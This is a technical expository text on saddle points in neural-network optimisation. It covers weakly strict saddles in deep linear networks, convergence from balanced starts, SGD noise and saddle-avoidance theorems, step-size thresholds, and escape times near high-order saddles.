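But the statement about weak strictness also has a gap. Its proof relies on the leading term p being linear in each weight matrix that is zero at the saddle, so its unmixed second derivatives are zero and p is harmonic. As the previous section explained, the Hessian of p at a critical point where p ≥ 0 then has a negative eigenvalue, unless the Hessian is zero. The proof does not rule out a zero Hessian, which occurs in a chain of four weights. There, the leading term at the origin is p = −w₁w₂w₃w₄, and both p and its Hessian are zero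 at the unit vector (1, 0, 0, 0). The origin is therefore not weakly strict, although it satisfies the stated condition.

We can work out which non-strict saddles of deep linear networks are weakly strict:

- A non-strict saddle other than the origin is never weakly strict, because it lies on a symmetry orbit with more than one point.
- With four or more layers, the origin fails the test for the same reason as in the four-weight chain.
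- With three layers, the origin is weakly strict exactly when XYᵀ is square and invertible. Otherwise p and its Hessian are both zero in some direction that changes only W₁ or only W₃.

The only non-strict saddle that is weakly strict is the origin, and only in some three-layer networks. The conserved matrices already show that almost no flow reaches the origin, so removing the tameness assumption from the theorem would not prove the rank conjecture.

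A test for the other saddles would have to ignore directions along each saddle's orbit. At the point (0, 0, 0, a) of the four-weight chain, with a ≠ 0, the leading term is −a·w₁w₂w₃. This term fails the test on ℝ⁴ because it does not depend on w₄, but on the other three coordinates it is a multiple of xyz and passes. A proof that blows up the whole set of saddles, instead of one point at a time, might use this, but it would also have to control how trajectories drift along the set.

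### Balanced starting points

Many papers on linear networks assume a balanced start, for which every Cⱼ is zero. Such starts form a null set, so the almost-everywhere theorem of Bah and colleagues gives no information about them. In the three-weight chain, the balanced starts are the points with |x| = |y| = |z|, which form eight rays. Four of these rays lead to the saddle at the origin. A random balanced start can therefore converge to a non-strict saddle with probability 1/2, even though a random start in the whole space almost never does.

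Eftekhari (2020), in *Training Linear Neural Networks*, studies gradient flow from balanced starts when the data are whitened and the network has a layer with one neuron, so that r = 1. The product then has the form W = s·uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and s > 0. Eftekhari restricts the starts to a region where W is positively correlated with the best rank-one fit σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ and s is not too small. Trajectories stay in this region and therefore away from the origin. Eftekhari proves that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from every balanced start in the region, except those in a set of Lebesgue measure zero. This exception weakens the result considerably, because the balanced starts already form a set of measure zero.

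Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer*, extend the analysis to all balanced starts in the same setting. Their equations lead to a simple criterion without an unspecified exceptional set. Let a = u₁·u and b = v₁·v measure how well u and v align with the best fit. Under gradient flow,

(a + b)' = s^(1−2/N)(σ₁ − uᵀZv)(a + b),
s' = N s^(2−2/N)(uᵀZv − s).

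The first equation shows that a + b never changes sign. Suppose that it is not zero at the start.

1. The number uᵀZv is at most σ₁, so |a + b| never decreases. It also cannot exceed 2.
2. By the second equation, s may shrink towards zero, but it does so slowly enough that the integral of s^(1−2/N) over time is infinite.
3. If uᵀZv stayed below σ₁ by a fixed amount, |a + b| would therefore grow without limit. Since uᵀZv never decreases, it must tend to σ₁.
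4. The second equation then drives s to σ₁, and W converges to the best rank-one fit.

So with a one-neuron layer and whitened data, every balanced start with W ≠ 0 and a + b ≠ 0 leads to a global minimum. If the input or the output has at least two dimensions, the starts with a + b = 0 are negligible among balanced starts. If both are one-dimensional, u and v are ±1 and a + b is zero for half of the starts, which matches the four rays of the three-weight chain. Neither Eftekhari nor Chen and colleagues resolve the case r > 1.

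Small random weights are approximately balanced, and networks that start from them often learn the singular values of Z one at a time, from largest to smallest. Wendin and Altafini explain that such a trajectory passes close to a non-strict saddle of rank 1, then one of rank 2, and so on. These saddles can therefore slow the trajectory even if it does not converge to any of them.

### Starts that stay away from non-strict saddles

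Other results guarantee convergence to a global minimum by ensuring that enough of the weight matrices keep full rank. Wendin and Altafini give such a condition on the conserved matrices. For three d × d layers, the condition is that W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ and W₃ᵀW₃ − W₂W₂ᵀ are positive definite at the start. These matrices are constant, so they stay positive definite, which keeps W₁ and W₃ invertible with singular values above a positive bound. For whitened data, the gradient with respect to W₂ is W₃ᵀ(W − Z)W₁ᵀ, so its norm is at least a fixed multiple of ‖W − Z‖, and the loss decays exponentially. This holds for every start that satisfies the condition, with no exceptional null set.

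Width can have a similar effect. Du and Hu proved that gradient descent from random Gaussian weights converges to a global minimum at an exponential rate if the hidden layers are wide enough, a result reviewed by Chen and colleagues. Hu and co-authors showed that with orthogonal starting matrices, the required width no longer depends on depth. Achour and colleagues (2022) interpret Du and Hu's proof as showing that, with enough width, gradient descent meets no non-strict saddles on its way to the minimum. Nguegnang and colleagues note that these width conditions exclude many autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input through a narrower hidden layer. For the excluded autoencoders with three or more layers, the general theorem still guarantees only a best fit of some rank.

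## What noise changes, and how long escape takes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, estimates the gradient from a few training examples at a time. This makes every step random, and not only the starting point. Its rule is

x(n+1) = x(n) − α(n)[∇f(x(n)) + z(n)],

where the error z(n) has mean zero given everything that happened before step n. If this noise persists at a saddle, even a trajectory that starts exactly there moves away. We can then ask how likely SGD is to converge to the saddle from a given start, and not only how large the set of bad starts is.

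With a constant step size and persistent noise, SGD does not converge to any point. Convergence theorems therefore assume shrinking step sizes, usually proportional to n^(−γ) with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

### One unstable direction with noise

Take f = (x² − y²)/2 with step sizes 1/(n + 2), as in the section on changing update rules. With noise, the unstable coordinate becomes

y(n) = ((n + 2)/2) · [y(0) − Σ 2z(i)/((i + 2)(i + 3))], summed over i = 0, …, n − 1,

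where z(i) now stands for the error in the y-direction. The factor in front grows without limit, so y can tend to zero only if the infinite sum equals y(0) exactly. If each z(i) is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the sum takes any particular value with probability zero. SGD therefore avoids the saddle from every start, including the starts on the line y = 0 from which gradient descent converges to it.

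Noise also shortens the escape from y = 10⁻⁶. With errors of ±0.01, |y| typically reaches 1 after about 500 steps, instead of two million.

Pemantle proved in 1990 that, with probability 1, SGD with vanishing steps avoids saddles whose Hessian is invertible and has a negative eigenvalue. Such saddles are isolated, so the result does not cover curves or surfaces of saddles.

### Whole manifolds of strict saddles

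In *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend the result to the strict saddle manifolds introduced earlier, on which the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues stay away from zero. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- f and its gradient are Lipschitz, f tends to infinity far from the origin, and the gradient does not tend to zero there;
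- the noise is bounded;
- the noise acts in every direction: for some c > 0, the positive part of u·z has mean at least c for every unit vector u, at every point x.

For step sizes proportional to n^(−γ) with 0 < γ ≤ 1, the probability that the distance between SGD and the manifold tends to zero is then 0 from any starting point. This also rules out trajectories that approach the manifold and drift along it without settling. The assumption that f itself is Lipschitz excludes polynomial losses, such as those in matrix factorisation, unless we change them far from the origin.

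The proof measures how far SGD is from the centre-stable manifold M of the whole set of saddles.

1. An energy function E is zero on M and positive elsewhere near the saddles. Under gradient flow, it grows exponentially off M.
2. One step of SGD multiplies E by about 1 + βα(n) for some β > 0, apart from noise and an error of order α(n)². On average, E therefore increases unless it is already as small as α(n).
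3. Close to M this growth is negligible, but the noise pushes SGD off M, because it acts in every direction. The mean of E² rises by at least a constant times α(n)² at each step.
4. A probabilistic lemma that goes back to Pemantle shows that such a process cannot converge to zero.

When γ > 1/2, adding up the remaining noise shows why the lemma holds. The sum of the noise after step n has variance of order n^(1−2γ), so its typical size is of order n^(1/2−γ), much larger than the step size n^(−γ). However large n is, this noise has a fixed chance of carrying E well above α(n), where the exponential growth dominates.

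### Noise that misses some directions

The third assumption often fails in machine learning. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*, point out that with N training examples, the errors lie in a subspace of dimension at most N − 1. ImageNet has about 10⁶ training images, while standard vision transformers have more than 10⁷ parameters, so there is no noise in most directions. SGD's noise also vanishes entirely at a critical point where the gradient of every example is zero.

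Qiu and colleagues replace this assumption with a random start. If the starting point has a probability density and the step sizes tend to zero but have an infinite sum, SGD converges to a strict saddle with probability zero, even if the noise vanishes at the saddle or acts in only a few directions. The theorem requires each example's update map to be invertible, which holds for small enough steps if the examples' gradients share a Lipschitz constant. It also requires some smoothness near the saddles and control of the accumulated noise. If the loss is smooth and averaged over finitely many examples, and examples are drawn independently at each step, then step sizes proportional to n^(−γ) at step n, with 1/2 < γ ≤ 1, satisfy the noise condition.

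The idea is to fix the entire noise sequence in advance. SGD then becomes a deterministic sequence of maps, but the saddle is generally not a fixed point of these maps and their derivatives there differ. At a saddle with Hessian H, the derivative at step n is

I − α(n)(H + J(n)),

where J(n) is the error in the sampled Hessian. Let R(n) be the sum of α(i)J(i) over all i ≥ n, which tends to zero. With the saddle at the origin, Qiu and colleagues use the new coordinates

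y(n) = (I − R(n))x(n).

Since R(n) = α(n)J(n) + R(n+1), the change from R(n) to R(n+1) cancels J(n), apart from products of small terms. In these coordinates, every step has the linear part I − α(n)H, plus small corrections. The Lyapunov–Perron method from earlier sections then shows that trajectories that stay near the saddle start on a Lipschitz graph. A countable cover extends this to saddles that form a continuum, and Fubini's theorem combines the results for all noise sequences.

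The theorem also covers random reshuffling, which goes through all the examples in a new random order in each pass. The errors within a pass depend on one another and generally do not average to zero, so the older proofs do not apply. The theorem's noise condition still holds for any sequence of orders if the squared step sizes have a finite sum. For functions with kinks, Qiu and colleagues prove that a proximal version of SGD avoids active strict saddles without first tilting the function.

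The 2026 theorem also applies to randomised coordinate descent, whose noise vanishes at every critical point. The theorem's conditions hold if f is twice continuously differentiable with a Lipschitz gradient and the steps are small enough and proportional to n^(−γ), with 1/2 < γ ≤ 1. The method then avoids non-isolated strict saddles too, which the fixed-step result of Chen and colleagues does not cover.

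Unlike the 2020 result, the new theorem does not rule out trajectories that drift along a set of saddles without converging to a point. It also requires the random start, because without noise in the unstable directions, SGD that starts on the stable set can stay there forever.

### Noise that makes a maximum attractive

Both theorems require a shrinking step size. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) show in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* that SGD with a constant step size can converge to a local maximum if the noise vanishes there.

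In one case of their example, the loss on a single training example is w²/2 or −w², with equal probability. The average loss is −w²/4, which has a maximum at 0. With step size 1, gradient descent on the average loss multiplies w by 1.5 at every step, so w moves away from the maximum. SGD instead sends w to 0 or to 3w, each with probability 1/2. Once w is 0 it stays there, because both possible gradients are zero. After 20 steps, the probability that SGD has not reached the maximum is less than one in a million.

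The mean of w still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step because the few runs that have not reached 0 have moved very far away. The mean is therefore a poor measure of escape here.

SGD can converge to the maximum at 0 without ever reaching it exactly. With step size 0.8, each step multiplies w by 0.2 or 2.6. Both maps are invertible, but the average of the factors' logarithms is about −0.33, so by the law of large numbers w tends to 0 from every start with probability 1. The same happens for all step sizes between 0.5 and about 1.28, except 1, where w reaches 0 exactly. Adding v²/2 to the loss, where v is a second parameter, turns the maximum into a strict saddle, and SGD converges to it from every starting point in the plane with probability 1.

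With a step size below 0.5, SGD escapes from every nonzero start. A shrinking step size eventually falls below 0.5, so the example does not contradict the theorem of Qiu and colleagues. The noise still slows the escape. At a step size of 0.25, |w| typically grows by about 6% per step, compared with 12.5% for gradient descent. Ziyin and colleagues note that similar noise can occur in a deep network when all its weights are near zero.

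### Urns and non-strict saddles

At a non-strict saddle, noise can carry a trajectory from the side where gradient descent approaches the saddle over to the side where it moves away. Whether this happens depends on how fast the noise fades.

In 1980, Hill, Lane and Sudderth studied a related question using an urn of red and black balls. If the fraction of red balls is x, the next ball added is red with probability g(x). When the urn holds n balls, adding another changes x by (g(x) − x)/(n + 1) on average, so the urn behaves like SGD with step sizes close to 1/n on a function V with V'(x) = x − g(x).

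They showed that the fraction converges to a solution p of g(p) = p. The probability of converging to a given p is positive if g'(p) < 1, when p is a minimum of V, and zero if g'(p) > 1, when p is a maximum. They left open the case where the graph of g touches the diagonal at p without crossing it, which makes p a saddle.

In 1991, Pemantle showed that the fraction can converge to such a saddle. Suppose that g(x) > x on both sides of p, so that x drifts up towards p from below and away from p above it. If (g(x) − x)/(p − x) has a limit c as x approaches p from below, convergence to p has positive probability when c < 1/2 and probability zero when c > 1/2. If g is smooth, its graph is tangent to the diagonal at p, so c = 0 and the fraction converges to p with positive probability.

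### The step-size threshold

Karatapanis (2018), in *One-dimensional System Arising in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, finds a similar threshold for slower schedules. The process is

x(n+1) = x(n) + n^(−γ)[h(x(n)) + z(n)], with 1/2 < γ < 1,

where the drift h behaves like |x|ᵏ near zero for some k > 1. For h = x², this is SGD on −x³/3. Its saddle at 0 attracts trajectories from the left and repels them on the right, so it is a mirror image of the saddle of x³. For bounded noise, the results are as follows:

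- If γ < 1/2 + 1/(2k), the process converges to the saddle with probability zero, provided that h(x) ≥ |x|ᵏ near zero and the variance of the noise stays above a positive number.
- If γ > 1/2 + 1/(2k), the process converges to the saddle with positive probability, provided that 0 < h(x) ≤ |x|ᵏ away from zero and that the process can still reach the attracting side near the saddle at arbitrarily late times.

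For a cubic potential, k = 2 and the threshold is 3/4. Karatapanis proves avoidance at this threshold for a continuous-time version of the process.

To see where the threshold comes from, we can compare the distance that remains to the saddle with the noise that remains. Without noise, n steps correspond to about n^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) units of gradient-flow time. Under x' = |x|ᵏ, a negative x approaches zero like t^(−1/(k−1)), so after n steps

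distance to the saddle ≈ n^(−(1−γ)/(k−1)), up to a constant factor.

The variance of all the noise still to come is proportional to the sum of i^(−2γ) over i ≥ n, which gives

remaining noise ≈ n^(−(γ−1/2)), up to a constant factor.

The remaining noise is larger than the distance when (1 − γ)/(k − 1) > γ − 1/2, which simplifies to γ < 1/2 + 1/(2k). In that case, the noise keeps carrying the process across the saddle. After each crossing, the process has a fixed chance of never returning, so it eventually escapes with probability 1. When γ is above this threshold, a process still on the attracting side becomes less and less likely to cross and can stay on that side forever.

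For the cubic potential with noise of variance 1, a start at −1/2 gives roughly these values after a million steps:

| γ | Distance to the saddle without noise | Typical size of the remaining noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

The same comparison explains Pemantle's constant 1/2 for urns. With steps of 1/n and a drift of c(p − x), the distance to the saddle shrinks like n^(−c), while the remaining noise shrinks like n^(−1/2).

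Gradient descent on x³ converges to the saddle from an interval of starting points, while SGD with step sizes n^(−0.6) and persistent noise avoids it from every starting point. With step sizes n^(−0.9), SGD can still get trapped. For step sizes n^(−γ), the threshold below which SGD avoids the saddle is lower for flatter saddles. It is 5/8 for x⁵ and tends to 1/2 as the exponent grows. SGD can therefore avoid any one of these saddles with a suitable γ, but no fixed γ above 1/2 works for all of them. For strict saddles, every γ up to 1 works.

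The theorem is one-dimensional, but we can use it for functions that separate into one-variable parts. For x² + y³, the y-coordinate follows a cubic process, so the threshold is again 3/4. For x³ + 3xy², whose saddle attracts a quarter of the plane under gradient flow, u = x + y and v = x − y each follow a cubic process. If γ < 3/4 and the noise persists in u or v, SGD avoids the saddle. If γ > 3/4 and the noise in u is independent of the noise in v, u and v can both converge to zero, so the saddle can trap SGD.

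### How long escape takes

Suppose gradient flow moves away from the saddle along a direction where f falls like a power of the distance r. The time to reach r = 1 depends strongly on that power.

| f along the escape direction | Growth of r | Time from 10⁻³ to 1 | Time from 10⁻⁶ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −r²/2 | r' = r | 7 | 14 |
| −r³/3 | r' = r² | 1,000 | 10⁶ |
| −r⁴/4 | r' = r³ | 500,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ |

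At a strict saddle, halving the initial distance adds about 0.7 time units to the escape time. The same change roughly doubles the escape time for r' = r² and roughly quadruples it for r' = r³. With step size 0.1, each time unit in the table takes about ten gradient descent steps.

### Deep networks that start near zero

A deep network with small initial weights starts near a high-order saddle at the origin. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long gradient flow takes to leave it. They consider networks with one output, squared loss and smooth activations such as tanh. The first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at a scale of about 1.

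For a chain of single linear neurons with equal small weights w, the equation near the saddle is approximately

w' = κΓw^(r−1),

where κ is the product of the other weights and Γ measures the linear correlation between the input and the target. The time to reach a small threshold ϑ is

- (ϑ − ε)/(κΓ) for r = 1;
- ln(ϑ/ε)/(κΓ) for r = 2;
- (ε^(−(r−2)) − ϑ^(−(r−2)))/((r − 2)κΓ) for r ≥ 3.

With κΓ = 1, ε = 0.01 and ϑ = 0.1, escape takes about 2.3 time units for two small layers, 90 for three and 4,950 for four.

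Rawal and DeWeese prove that the escape time depends on ε in the same way for nonlinear networks of any width. The exponent depends on the number of small layers, not the total depth, so a ten-layer network with two small layers still escapes in logarithmic time.

With a nonlinear activation σ, the conservation law for linear networks holds only approximately. The difference between the squared norms of neighbouring weight matrices changes at a rate that depends on zσ'(z) − σ(z), where z is a neuron's input. For tanh this is about −2z³/3 near zero, so the small layers stay almost balanced until the network escapes, and their growth still approximately follows the scalar equation. In simulations with one to six small layers, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each r at the smallest ε, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other values of ε.

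The theorem requires Γ > 0 and a start at which the linearised network already correlates positively with the target. In the three-weight chain of the previous section, this means xyz > 0, which excludes the four rays that lead to the origin. It also excludes nearby starts that come close to the saddle before turning away, and these can take much longer to escape.

### A saddle whose order grows with the input

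*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of saddles that become flatter as the problem grows. The networks are tree tensor networks, which extend deep linear networks by arranging multi-input maps in a tree. The target is the parity of n bits (whether an odd number of them are 1).

If every entry of every map is 1/2, the network gives the two possible answers equal weight for every input. Furman and colleagues prove that this point θ₀ is a saddle and that near it

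L(θ) − L(θ₀) ≥ −C‖θ − θ₀‖^(n/2+1)

for some constant C that may depend on n. For 16 bits, the loss can therefore fall no faster than the ninth power of the distance.

This bound also limits the speed of gradient flow. A trajectory that travels a distance D in time t lowers the loss by at least D²/t, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose that a trajectory near θ₀ is at distance R/2 and its loss is no higher than L(θ₀). To reach distance R, it needs at least

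R^(−(n/2−1))/(4C)

units of time. For 16 bits, moving from distance 0.05 to 0.1 takes at least 10⁷/(4C).

Furman and colleagues also prove that a local minimum is global if its parameters have the smallest norm among all parameters that compute the same function. They suggest that high-order saddles, rather than poor local minima, can make such targets hard to learn. The bound at θ₀ alone does not prove this, because training might not pass near θ₀. A separate theorem shows that gradient descent cannot learn every parity function in polynomially many steps, but that theorem concerns parities of an unknown subset of the bits.

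### Exponential time at strict saddles

Du and colleagues found exponential escape times at strict saddles, with fairly natural random starts. A simple calculation shows that the delay can build up when a trajectory passes a sequence of saddles.

Suppose the trajectory leaves each saddle along a different coordinate, which grows at rate 1 there but shrinks at rate 2 near the earlier saddles. If leaving the first saddle takes 7 time units, the second coordinate shrinks by a factor of e¹⁴ during that time and takes 14 units to recover. The third coordinate shrinks for 21 units and takes 42 to recover. The escape time continues to triple at each later saddle, so leaving the tenth takes about 92,000 units.

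Such delays can occur with only two variables. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a function on which gradient descent takes exponentially many steps when it starts in an exponentially thin band around one axis.

Adding a little noise prevents the delay from building up. In the calculation above, a random perturbation of size 10⁻³ at each saddle would shorten every escape to about 7 time units. Du and colleagues note that perturbed gradient descent takes polynomial time to find an approximate local minimum, meaning a point where the gradient is small and no Hessian eigenvalue is far below zero.

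The noise does not have to act in every direction for this. In *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018) assume only that the stochastic gradient's component along the direction of lowest curvature has a mean square of at least some fixed value. Under smoothness and boundedness conditions, gradient descent with occasional SGD steps then reaches a point with gradient at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue below about −ε^(2/5). This takes about ε⁻² steps, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of parameters. Their bound for SGD alone is about ε⁻¹⁰. In their experiments on neural networks, the component along the direction of lowest curvature stayed substantial as the networks became wider and deeper. The condition fails in the example of Ziyin and colleagues, where the stochastic gradient vanishes at the maximum.

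### Using higher derivatives

These guarantees say nothing about non-strict saddles, which also have zero gradient and no negative Hessian eigenvalue. To rule them out, an algorithm has to use higher derivatives. Furman and colleagues call x a p-th order local minimum if, for some constant C and all y near x,

f(y) − f(x) ≥ −C‖y − x‖^(p+1).

The saddle of x³ is a second-order local minimum in this sense, but not a third-order one.

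In *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, Anandkumar and Ge (2016) give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate third-order local minima. The algorithm combines steps based on the Hessian with random steps in directions where the third derivatives outweigh the Hessian.

The third-order problem is manageable because cubic terms change sign when we reverse direction. Suppose the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue and the cubic term is not zero everywhere on the Hessian's null space. A random direction u in that space then gives a nonzero cubic term with probability 1, because the zeros of a nonzero polynomial have measure zero. So either u or −u leads downhill. For x² + y³, the null space is the y-axis, and the function decreases in the negative y direction.

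Anandkumar and Ge also prove that finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. Reversing direction no longer helps, because a quartic term Q has the same value at u and −u. Even deciding whether Q is negative anywhere is NP-hard. For example,

Q(u) = Σ Mᵢⱼuᵢ²uⱼ²

is never negative exactly when vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v without negative entries, and checking this property of a matrix M is NP-hard.

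We could look for a direction where Q is negative by following Q downhill on the unit sphere, but the search can end at a local minimum where Q is positive. Weakly strict saddles have no such minima, so the search finds a negative direction from almost every initial direction, although it may take exponential time.
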